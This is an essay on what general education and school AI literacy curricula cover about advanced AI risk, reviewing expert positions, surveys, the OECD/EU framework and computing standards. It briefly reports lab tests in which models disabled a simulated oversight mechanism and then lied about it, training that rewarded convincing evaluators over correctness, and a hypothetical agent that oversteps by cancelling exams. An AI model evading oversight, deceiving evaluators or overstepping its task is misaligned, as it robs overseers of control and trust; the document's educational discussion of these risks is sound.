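# What general education courses should teach non-specialists about advanced AI risk

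## What advanced AI risk is and what non-specialists need to decide about it

Advanced AI risk is the possibility of severe, large-scale harm from highly capable artificial intelligence (AI), through misuse, loss of human control or effects on whole societies. It includes existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future, but much of it is far less severe. One example is an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts a country's hospitals for a month. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, and some doubt that the subject deserves the attention it gets.

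Most of the people who will have to act on advanced AI risk will never study it professionally. They vote for governments that regulate AI, or they work as nurses, accountants and teachers and have to judge how far to trust its output. Universities can reach them through general education courses, which are meant for students of every subject and have no technical prerequisites. Such a course tries to teach AI literacy, the knowledge, skills and attitudes a non-specialist needs to use, judge and help govern AI. *AI literacy as a core component of AI education* (Tadimalla and Maher, 2025) describes a one-credit course of this kind that runs from the technology to its effects on society. How much of a course should cover advanced AI risk depends partly on what students will later have to decide, and partly on how much is known about the risk.

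### Trained systems, agents and control

Developers train a chatbot on examples instead of writing out every step it follows. They start with a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Whenever the network makes a mistake on an example, the training procedure adjusts the connections a little. After billions or trillions of examples, the network can produce fluent text or working code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a further stage in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. Developers can test the finished system and steer it to a degree, but they cannot tell how it will behave by reading its code, the way a programmer who writes payroll software can point to the line that computes the tax.

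Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Training can fail to do this because the developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a sensible reward. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old place.

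Such failures matter more once a system can act, because it may complete a wrong action before anyone has checked it, while a wrong answer has no effect until somebody uses it. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running software, rather than only answering questions. For example, a chatbot lists flights, while an agent can go to the airline's site and buy the ticket.

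Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues say this requires systems that are able to undermine control, tend to use that ability, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. From evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems did not yet have the necessary capabilities. They also described laboratory tests in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.

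Any statement about what AI can do should include a date. In February 2026, the same assessment reported that most experts agreed AI could not manage multi-day projects or mathematics that needs novel insight. AI has since solved long-open mathematical problems, including one that *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered in July. Agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an investor's annual review, describes agents doing valuable work in software and science. However, a system that does well on a hard problem can still fail on an easy one.

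### Three families of risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The evidence differs a good deal from one to the next.

Criminals already misuse AI for fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images, although nobody has good figures on how often. Criminal groups and attackers associated with states also use it in cyberattacks. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help a novice develop such weapons.

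AI malfunctions range from errors most users have seen, such as invented facts and faulty code, to loss of control. Loss of control has not occurred, and the evidence that it could comes from laboratory studies and theoretical arguments. The experts whom Bengio and colleagues consulted disagree on whether it is plausible.

Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI, even when every system works as designed. Studies from the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment, while other studies found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. People may also lose skills and judgement as they hand tasks over to AI.

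The three families make a convenient syllabus, but the 2026 assessment deliberately covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It therefore leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, all of which the 2025 edition included. A teacher who uses the list without adding to it takes a side, probably without noticing, in the dispute over which harms come first.

### Three positions

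Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. "It" is superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at practically every mental task. They argue that developers grow such systems rather than design them, so training will leave a system with aims that nobody chose. In their view, a superintelligence with strange aims would have uses for the resources people live on and the means to take them, and humanity would not get a second attempt. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describing a similar danger, a machine that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and destroys humanity while pursuing something else. This reasoning leads to calls for a halt, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature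 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for one that would bind every relevant company and government. The weakest step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is the inference that because training is imprecise, the result will be lethal. Critics reply that AI may never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch the danger in time.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call AI a "normal technology", in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They separate the invention of a method from its adoption, and expect adoption to take decades because firms, laws and habits change slowly. That would leave people time to decide how much power to give AI. They would rather make society resilient than try to stop the technology from spreading, and they worry that drastic controls would concentrate power. Much of their argument depends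 on how fast AI is adopted. Bengio and colleagues report that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, with at least 700 million weekly users by their count. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that trying a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganizing a hospital around one.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, whose book *The AI Con* also came out in 2025, put present harms first. They regard "AI" as a marketing label, and chatbots as machines that string together plausible text without understanding it. In their view, predictions of doom and of abundance both advertise the product. Meanwhile, they argue, people lose benefits to faulty automated decisions, live under surveillance and see their work taken as training data. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the underlying objection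 the "distraction argument". It holds that money, talent and attention are finite, and that speculative dangers draw them away from people already suffering harm. Bender and Hanna's low estimate of what the systems can do is hard to reconcile with the results of 2026, but their case about harm still holds, because even a crude system can ruin someone's life.

The camps overlap more than you would expect from their slogans. Narayanan was a senior adviser to the international assessment and Kapoor was one of its writers, and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, said in 2023 that he saw a 20% probability of a catastrophic outcome. But when Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 conference papers on AI safety and AI ethics from 2020 to 2025, they found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within one field.

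### What researchers answer depends on the question

A survey can't settle how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. In 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered that wording, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

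Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them took the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the survey, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This eases the suspicion that only worried people replied, but it doesn't address Dietterich's objection to the wording.

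*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the newest large survey of AI researchers, analysed 4,260 responses. Instead of asking for probabilities, it asked researchers an open question about what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. About 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation, 7% jobs, 5% hype, and 4% alignment and control. The paper concludes that researchers see AI as a normal technology.

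That conclusion goes further than the question allows. Respondents could name only one worry, and a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well worry more about fraud, so the 2023 median and the 3% can both be accurate. The response rate was also under 8%, and the survey was conducted in the summer of 2024, well before the agents of 2026. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a summary by Karanam, a member of the same team, makes an even stronger claim by answering its title with "our survey suggests not".

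More recent figures are for catastrophe, a much broader category than extinction. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts on AI risk, run with MIT FutureTech in three anonymous rounds. It counts an event as a catastrophe if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, so a financial loss far less severe than extinction can qualify. If nobody acts to reduce the risks over the next five years, the experts think 18 of 24 kinds of risk are each more than 10% likely to produce a catastrophe. With pragmatic countermeasures, the number falls to five.

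Individual estimates are even less reliable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates of the chance of "doom" that range from above 95% for Yudkowsky to below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and warns that people mean different things by the word. It puts the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* puts it at 50%. A student who saw only one of these figures for Hinton would have no reason to suspect that sources disagree.

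### Hype and dismissal

Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them should happen. Hype and dismissal are opposite errors of calibration. Hype is stating a capability, benefit or danger of AI with more confidence than the evidence warrants, and dismissal is giving one less weight than the evidence warrants.

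One person can commit both hype and dismissal in a single sentence, though people often associate hype with enthusiasts and dismissal with sceptics. A salesman who promises that a diagnostic tool outperforms any doctor and brushes off questions about its mistakes is hyping a capability and dismissing a danger. An activist can do the reverse by calling chatbots useless while overstating the damage they do. Students can easily practise spotting both errors with the surveys. Someone who reports the Queensland result as "experts see a 10% chance of extinction" is hyping a danger, and someone who reads the 3% as proof that the other 97% see no such danger is dismissing one.

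A course should admit that calibration can't be checked for forecasts of extinction. Extinction could happen only once, so nobody has a track record of forecasting it, and Yudkowsky's 95% and LeCun's 0.01% can't be scored in the ordinary way. Benaich publishes smaller forecasts about AI every year and later grades them, and students could do the same within a single term.

### What the public already believes

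Students will arrive with opinions about AI. In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64% said that AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Thirty-nine per cent trusted neither party to handle the issue well.

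Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) supports the main finding, with 63% choosing "too quickly" in February. Another 16% said they were not sure, and only 19% thought the pace was about right, compared with 27% in the AP-NORC poll. Some people who call the pace about right in polls may have no opinion but have to pick an answer. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more while thinking worse of it, and that seven in ten expected it to cut jobs. In Australia, 94% of 933 people expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

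So a course has little need to persuade people that AI deserves caution. The polls don't measure what people would give up for that caution, and opinion can shift quickly once people are told the price. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% said they would support a new data centre in their area. Support dropped to 23% if the centre added $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50.

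### The decisions

The most obvious decision for voters is how AI should be regulated. Hiscott and colleagues report that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. Voters can reasonably ask whether a government should permanently have the power to delay a public release, and which part of government should hold it. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured careful development but disagreed on who should oversee it, with 28% choosing the technology industry itself, 26% the states and 24% Congress. It is also hard to know when to regulate, because acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

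Liability gets less attention and may matter as much. If an AI agent empties a customer's account by mistake, courts or lawmakers have to decide whether the developer, the bank that deployed the agent or the customer who gave the instruction bears the loss, and their answer affects how careful each will be. Another decision is how to spend public money, which can go to data centres, safety research, or hardening hospitals and power grids against attacks that get through. The three camps would spend it differently, and Yudkowsky and Soares would also want voters to consider an international halt.

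Professionals face a more frequent decision about when to rely on an AI system, when to supervise it and when to refuse to use it. Supervision is less safe than it sounds because people do it badly. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. They also cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided fell by about 6% after some months of working with AI support. An employer who puts "a human in the loop" has to ask whether that person has time to check the system's output and will still have the skill to do so in a year.

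Bengio and colleagues give three considerations for deciding when to refuse a use of AI, none of which needs technical training: how critical the surrounding system is, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. A hospital pharmacist might have an AI system draft labels and personally check each one. If the hospital proposes to let the same system change prescriptions overnight, with nobody on shift to stop it, the pharmacist has grounds to refuse, even if the labels have all been accurate.

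## The European and OECD school framework for AI literacy

The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, joined the European Commission in publishing a framework for AI literacy in primary and secondary schools on 18 June 2026. The final text, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD and European Union, 2026), is not legally binding, and ministries, publishers and teachers may use whichever parts suit them. European schools may soon teach students to make decisions such as letting an AI system draft labels but not change prescriptions. University teachers can use the framework to see what students may one day know about AI when they arrive, and what they probably won't know.

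The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* defines AI literacy by what people need to "thrive in a world influenced by AI". The framework also covers public questions, but most of the lessons start from a tool that pupils use or come across in their own lives.

### Four domains and 19 competences

The framework lists 19 competences, or things a pupil should be able to do, in four domains. The first domain, Engage with AI, is the foundation and has seven: noticing where AI is being used, describing how it works without the usual misconceptions, deciding whether to accept its output, examining its recommendations, comparing its energy use, explaining how it can amplify bias, and judging a use of it against ethical principles.

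The other domains have four competences each. In Create with AI, pupils use AI to develop ideas, build prototypes and get feedback, and learn to respect other people's intellectual property. In Manage AI, they decide whether a task needs AI, choose a suitable system, divide the work between people and machines, and monitor the result. Shape AI comes last because it builds on the rest. Pupils investigate what a system is for, test it against criteria, think about the data behind it and propose improvements.

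Each competence comes with "learner expectations" at a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level. The levels don't correspond to ages, because pupils start with very different experience of AI. For energy use, beginners list the classroom devices that need charging. Intermediate pupils explain how the energy used to train a large model compares with a household's, and advanced pupils research data centres and look for policies that would limit the environmental damage. Each level also has a short lesson idea, called a learning scenario.

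The competences draw on 17 knowledge statements. The German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), groups these into four categories: how AI works, how it reflects human choices, what it can and cannot do, and its role in society. It also lists seven skills, such as critical thinking, and six attitudes, such as curiosity. The online version of the framework, which the project calls the AILit Framework, shows which knowledge statements each competence draws on. It is more useful than the English PDF for teachers tracing those links, because the PDF seems to repeat lines from other competences under Create 1 and Create 4.

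### What the consultation changed

The European Commission and the OECD published a review draft, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, in May 2025. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on it. Teachers made up 41% of survey respondents, and eleven EU education ministries took part. A summary on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform still describes the earlier structure, with 22 competences and a last domain called "designing AI".

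In *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, an article on the project's website, Rowe (2026) describes how feedback shaped the final text. Educators wanted something they could use in the subjects they already teach, not an additional subject. The drafters responded with the three levels of expectations and with lesson ideas for every competence, including some that need no computer. Participants also asked for more attention to children's wellbeing, so the final text puts more weight on reflection and self-regulation and treats choosing not to use AI as a competent decision. As in the draft, ethics is spread across all four domains.

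None of the changes Rowe describes concerns severe or large-scale harm. That isn't surprising, since teachers were the largest group of respondents and were likely to focus on planning lessons.

### Looking for the three families of risk

The table below shows what the 19 competences and 17 knowledge statements include about misuse, loss of control and effects on whole societies. "Implied" means a teacher could infer the risk from the wording but a pupil probably wouldn't. Numbers such as 3.2 refer to knowledge statements.

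| | Named | Only implied | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Disinformation and manipulation (3.2, Engage 6) | Deliberately increasing bias (2.5) | Fraud, cyberattacks, weapons |
| Loss of control | Nothing | Autonomy (1.2), training by reward (2.4), unpredictable output (3.3), opacity (3.4), human agency (4.1), supervision (Manage 4), testing (Shape 2) | AI agents, systems that resist correction, existential risk |
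| Effects on whole societies | Bias (2.5, Engage 6), influence on opinion (Engage 1 and 4), energy and carbon (1.5, Engage 5), regulation (4.2) | Concentration of power (Engage 6), changes to creative work (Create 4) | Mass unemployment, failure of shared infrastructure |

The remaining items have little or no bearing on severe harm. They include the other three competences in Create with AI, which are about brainstorming, pictures and feedback. They also include the statements on where training data comes from (2.2) and how systems collect data from users (2.3).

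The framework presents misuse of AI mainly as a problem of information. The wording closest to misuse is a warning in 3.2 about "misrepresentation and manipulation". In the advanced lesson for Engage 6, pupils study how people used AI to influence a real event, and the section on skills adds cyberbullying and deepfakes. A pupil could meet every expectation without learning that criminals use AI to break into computer systems.

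Loss of control is harder to find. Statement 1.2 mentions "varying levels of autonomy, adaptiveness and accuracy", and four competences draw on it, but their lessons cover rules and patterns, the purpose of a tool, test criteria and data, not autonomy. Statement 2.4 explains that systems can learn by trial and error, guided by rewards. It doesn't mention that a system can learn the wrong thing from a sensible reward, like the AI that kept heading for where the coin used to be.

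Statement 3.4 would help most. It says that explaining how an algorithm reaches its results can be difficult or even impossible, and it cites Yoshua Bengio. But it is the only one of the 17 statements that no competence draws on. Two advanced lessons mention transparency as one factor among several, so a good teacher may cover the point anyway.

The framework covers effects on society much better. Pupils learn that bias can have consequences for "entire societies", discuss how social media recommendations might affect votes, and read that AI systems should be "understood, audited and regulated". Most of this is about harm that is already happening. The framework includes a good part of Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's case, including the working conditions of the people who label data, but almost none of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's.

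Some of the framework's wording could also give pupils a wrong mental model of what makes AI work or go wrong. Engage 2 teaches them to avoid phrases such as "AI thinks", which is sensible with children who may treat a chatbot as a friend. The advanced lesson then has them explain AI tools in terms of "programmed processes rather than human qualities". That phrase describes payroll software better than a trained chatbot, and a pupil who believes it will expect an engineer to be able to fix a chatbot's mistake by finding the faulty line of code.

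Pupils also learn that generative AI lacks human "understanding and intent". They may conclude that something without intentions can't work against anyone, but a chess program has no human intentions and still takes away its opponent's escape squares. Arguments about loss of control depend only on a system being good at reaching some goal.

Statement 3.1 lists critical thinking and originality among the things AI lacks and only simulates. The definition of originality is debatable, but AI has now solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and it is hard to see what would count as original if that does not. The statement dismisses a capability, even though the document is meant to correct misconceptions.

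### A lesson on self-driving cars

One existing lesson comes close to covering loss of control. At the intermediate level of Manage 4, pupils watch short videos of self-driving cars in different traffic situations. They compare the cars' decisions with what a human driver might have done, and discuss when human judgement should override the algorithm.

A teacher could start by changing one word and asking when a person *could* override it. The teacher could stop the video two seconds before the car brakes. To step in, the person in the seat would have to be watching, realise what the car was about to do, have time to react and have a working brake or wheel. Pupils can remove these conditions one at a time, by imagining that the passenger is reading messages or that the car is a taxi with no steering wheel. They soon notice that "a human can always take over" is a claim about the car's design,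 and that it may be false.

Next, the teacher asks how the maker would find out why a car had swerved, which puts the neglected statement 3.4 to use.

The lesson then moves from the car to an AI agent. Suppose the school gives an agent access to its email account one evening and tells it to sort out next week's timetable. By morning it has sent 400 messages, some of them cancelling exams. Someone in the class will say "just switch it off", and the teacher can ask who was awake to do that, who had the password, and how anyone would take back the messages.

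A person can still stop the car by braking and the email agent by logging in, so none of this is yet loss of control in the full sense. The teacher should say so plainly, or pupils will think the car rebelled. Older pupils could hear about the laboratory tests in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, as long as they also hear that experts disagree about what such tests mean for the real world.

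Misuse and effects on society need only one question each. If a thief broke into the manufacturer's servers and could send instructions to every car at once, what could they do? What would happen if every car in the country installed the same faulty update on the same morning? Unlike one driver's mistake, a software fault can recur wherever the software runs.

Finally, pupils sort everything they have discussed into three groups: things that have happened, things researchers have shown in a laboratory, and things people have argued could happen. The lesson takes perhaps an hour and needs no AI tool. Its weakness is that cars are familiar and have brakes, so pupils still have to make a large jump to software that could work around its supervisors.

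### PISA 2029 and what schools will teach

The framework may have more influence through PISA, the OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment, than through its own text. PISA compares 15-year-olds across countries, and in 2029 it will include media and AI literacy for the first time, according to AI Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026). The AILit Framework contributes to PISA's "innovative domain", which covers a subject beyond reading, mathematics and science. The PISA Governing Board approved the framework for the OECD in April 2026.

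The assessment, though, has its own specification, separate from the framework. This specification covers media literacy more broadly and explains how to write and mark the questions. The assessment is meant to measure how well pupils critically navigate digital media that AI increasingly influences. A pupil could do well on it without ever having considered an AI system that acts by itself.

Pupils get no grade from PISA, so they have little reason to study for it. Ministries are under more pressure, because the OECD publishes results by country and a minister whose country does badly has to explain why. An obvious response is to add the tested subject to the curriculum. Publishers then write chapters on it, and teachers who are short of time drop untested material. After Germany's poor results in the first PISA round, its states agreed on national standards for core subjects. The effect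 may be weaker for AI literacy, because it is tested as the innovative domain, which changes each round, and a ministry can wait for the next one.

Tests also favour questions whose right answers markers in dozens of countries can agree on. Markers can agree on whether a chatbot's restaurant tip is out of date, but they cannot agree on how likely AI is to escape human control. They can still tell better answers from worse ones to "Who could stop this system, and how quickly?" without taking a position on extinction.

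### DigComp, UNESCO and the Council of Europe

DigComp 3.0, the 2025 edition of the EU's digital competence framework, is for citizens of all ages, so it suits general education students better than a school document does. The think tank interface describes it as integrating AI across all of its competences, which include searching for information, communicating and staying safe online. AI has no section of its own. This approach works well for risks that come with a person's own use of AI, such as a wrong answer or a leaked password. It works less well for dangers that reach people whether or not they use a chatbot, because those dangers belong to no particular digital task. Interface also argues that general frameworks like this one are not enough for workers, because different jobs require different depths of knowledge.

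UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, published its AI competency framework for students in 2024, and the European framework builds on it. The UNESCO framework has twelve competencies in four strands: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, techniques and applications, and system design. The first strand includes human accountability and citizenship in the era of AI, so political responsibility is a distinct topic, whereas in the European framework it is scattered across the text. A teacher who wanted to discuss who should be able to halt a dangerous system could introduce the question more easily with the UNESCO framework.

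The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, approaches AI literacy through law and democracy. Its 2024 convention on AI requires the countries that join it to promote digital literacy in all parts of the population, and specifically mentions expert skills for people who assess and reduce the risks of AI. In a text on digital transformation, the Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) says that technology alone does not determine whether AI destroys or creates jobs, and calls for social dialogue and retraining. Immediately afterwards, it welcomes the work on the school framework, although employment is one of the framework's larger gaps.

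### Is the restraint justified?

The best reason for leaving out the worst outcomes of advanced AI is that the framework starts in primary school. Learning about superintelligence could worry an eight-year-old, who can do nothing about it. Children can use what they learn about ethics, bias and checking answers right away.

Teachers are also poorly prepared. The OECD and European Union cite a 2024 international survey in which only one teacher in three used AI, three in four said they lacked the knowledge and skills to teach with it, and fewer than 40% had received any training on the subject. If these teachers are asked to explain loss of control, some will repeat what they have seen in films and others will laugh it off. Including little about the topic in the framework may therefore do less harm than having it taught badly.

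AI literacy is also relevant to teenagers' daily lives. In a 2025 European survey, 88% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 96% of 16- to 18-year-olds used AI tools at least a few times a week. The European Commission puts the share of teenagers who use AI at 68%, so the exact figure is uncertain but large. In the United States, 72% of teenagers in one survey had tried an AI companion, a chatbot designed for personal conversation. Bender and Hanna could say that schools should deal with this current use before anything speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that people who check what AI tells them and know when not to use it give a society the kind of resilience they recommend.

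These arguments are weaker for the last years of secondary school. Pupils at the advanced level already analyse data centre policy and the effect of algorithms on voters, which both go beyond personal use. Teachers are no better prepared to explain why facial recognition works less well for some groups, but the framework includes a lesson on it instead of dropping the topic. Teenagers will hear about AI and extinction even if schools don't mention it, mostly from people selling a product or promoting a video. Yudkowsky and Soares would object more fundamentally that if the danger is as near as they believe, adulthood is too late to start teaching people about it.

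The framework's restraint seems right for primary schools, but it is hard to defend for 16-year-olds, because many of them will vote within a few years and those who don't go on to university may never have another lesson about AI. Small changes would fix this, and none would require anyone to accept a forecast of catastrophe. Statement 1.2 could include the fact that some systems carry out many steps without a person approving each one. Manage 4 could draw on the statement about opacity, and students could spend one lesson discussing who is able to stop a system and how.

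Pupils who sit the PISA test at 15 in 2029 will reach university around 2032. Until then, a general education course can't assume its students have learned even what the framework covers. Even afterwards, it will probably have to teach AI agents, loss of control and large-scale misuse from the beginning.

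## Introductory computing: the CS2023 guidelines and school computing standards

A student who wants to understand AI may well take an introductory computing course, and the people who planned that course probably consulted the CS2023 guidelines. Kumar, Raj and colleagues (2024) wrote these guidelines, *Computer Science Curricula 2023*, for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). New editions come out about once a decade, and research universities, liberal arts colleges and community colleges around the world use them, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*. The guidelines describe a whole degree, but a general education student may take only one of its courses.

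### What every computer science graduate must know

CS2023 divides computer science into 17 knowledge areas and labels the topics in each by importance, as ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) explains. Every graduate must know the "CS Core" topics, which take about 270 classroom hours, or nearly seven 40-hour courses. "KA Core" topics (for "knowledge area") are for deeper study, and each department chooses which areas to teach them in. All other topics are non-core. Most core topics also have a skill level: explain, apply, evaluate or develop.

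AI has 12 CS Core hours, and Society, Ethics, and the Profession has 18. The table lists the material in both areas that bears on safety, alignment, autonomy or severe harm. The AI entries come from ACM's chapter *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, and the others come from the chapter on Society, Ethics, and the Profession in the final report of ACM (2024). The hours are for whole units, which also cover many other topics.

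| Unit | CS Core topics | Hours | KA Core topics | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI: fundamental issues | What an agent is, degrees of autonomy, agents that pursue goals | 2 | More on agents, AI's impact on security | 1 |
| AI: knowledge and reasoning | None | 1 | Utility and decision making | 2 |
| AI: machine learning | Learning from rewards, a model's pitfalls, unintended consequences | 4 | Objective functions, more on learning from rewards, explainability | 6 |
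| AI: applications and societal impact | Underspecified problems, failings of generative AI, trust, human oversight and regulation | 3 | The same issues in more depth | 3 |
| Society: social context | Safety of all kinds, human oversight of AI in civic life (both "evaluate") | 3 | Growth and control of AI ("explain") | 2 |
| Society: professional ethics | Liability and safety, whether a product should be built at all, reporting unethical designs (all "apply") | 2 | Awareness of consequences ("apply"), whistleblowing, rushing to market (both "explain") | 2 |
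| Society: security and crime | Fraud, cyberterrorism, attacks on power grids and pipelines | 2 | Computer crime laws | 1 |
| Society: sustainability | Environmental and social impacts of computing, including AI | 1 | Systemic effects of generative AI | 1 |
| Society: economies of computing | None | 0 | Effects of automation and AI on jobs | 1 |

Neither chapter has a topic called alignment, loss of control or catastrophe. Autonomous weapons, liability for autonomous robots and human control of robots are non-core topics in the robotics unit, so a student can earn a computer science degree without discussing any of them.

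The required topics are still a better start than the European school framework because they include what an agent is and how autonomous it can be. Computer scientists use "agent" for anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, which can include a thermostat. Students also have to consider whether a product should be built. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would want them to ask this about superintelligence, and Emily Bender and Alex Hanna would want them to ask it about facial recognition.

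The unit on applications and societal impact has only three CS Core hours to cover at least one application of AI, two kinds of generative model and six societal issues. An even split would leave about 20 minutes for human oversight and regulation.

The material is also ageing. ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* (2023) records that in October 2023 one reviewer of a draft found the AI area "very archaic" because it gave too little space to deep learning. The final chapter states that it is current for 2023 and that teachers should keep up with the field themselves.

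### What one course includes

A student who takes only the first course will probably meet very little of this. The AI course that ACM recommends comes after programming, data structures, algorithms, discrete mathematics and probability. The first course is mostly programming. *Body of Knowledge*, a table of the hours in each area, lists 43 CS Core hours for programming fundamentals, which is more than a whole course.

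ACM wants departments to teach social and ethical topics from the first year and within technical courses, and regards a single, separate ethics course as against the spirit of the guidelines. This works for students who complete the degree, because they return to ethics as they learn to build things, but it works badly for everyone else, because most of the ethics is in courses they will never take.

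Media Computation, one of the introductory programming courses that Kumar and colleagues suggest, teaches students to program by working with images and other digital media. Four of its 39 hours are on the social side of computer graphics, which covers deepfakes, facial recognition that misidentifies people, misleading charts and the copyright in images used to train AI. These are good topics for a beginner, and they support Bender and Hanna's case about present harms. But a student could pass the course without hearing about AI agents or who supervises them.

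### The 2026 school standards and AP Computer Science Principles

Some American students will have studied computing before university. The Computer Science Teachers Association (CSTA) released new school standards on 14 July 2026, according to SDCOE's *CSTA Computer Science Standards 2026 Released at July National Conference* (2026). States decide whether to adopt them, and 46 now have computer science standards of some kind. To illustrate why everyone needs the subject, CSTA (2026) gives the example in its opening pages of a pupil who wonders, "Should I vote for the candidate who promises to regulate AI?"

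School computing standards prepare pupils for part of what they will have to decide about AI as voters. CSTA's *AI in the Foundational Standards* (2026) lists what all pupils should learn and marks the standards related to AI. Under these standards, high school pupils evaluate the reasons behind a law on computing systems, propose changes to a policy to reduce risks to society, and debate how human and artificial intelligence differ and what follows for human responsibility. They also evaluate the "long-term impacts" of how people design, use and regulate technology.

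Half of the 46 high school standards for all pupils have an AI tag, but pupils will study less AI than this suggests. CSTA's *AI as Part of CS* explains that the tag also covers anything "foundational to AI literacy", and one tagged standard is about how diverse teams solve problems. None of the 46 mentions AI agents, loss of control or catastrophe. Where "alignment" appears, it refers to whether code meets a program's requirements. Pupils who want to study more AI can take an optional specialty in it.

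Advanced Placement (AP) Computer Science Principles is a high school course from the College Board that many universities accept for credit. The impact of computing is one of five "big ideas" in the course framework introduced in 2020, and it accounts for 21–26% of the multiple-choice questions. Students learn that an innovation can have effects its makers did not intend, and that people have used machine learning to discriminate against groups. The framework has no topic on AI systems that people cannot correct or stop. The College Board revises the framework every few years, so a university teacher should check which edition incoming students took.

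### The standard textbook

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig textbook that many AI courses use, gives long-term risk a much larger place. In the first chapter of the fourth edition (2020), Russell and Norvig criticise the usual way of building AI, which is to give a machine a fixed objective and make it as good as possible at achieving it. People rarely manage to write down everything they want, so a more capable machine may do more damage pursuing the wrong objective. Russell and Norvig compare this to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat.

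Their remedy is a machine that is uncertain about what people want. It has a reason to let someone switch it off, because that person may know about a mistake it has missed. A later chapter covers ethics and safety, including what AI developers can learn from other kinds of engineering.

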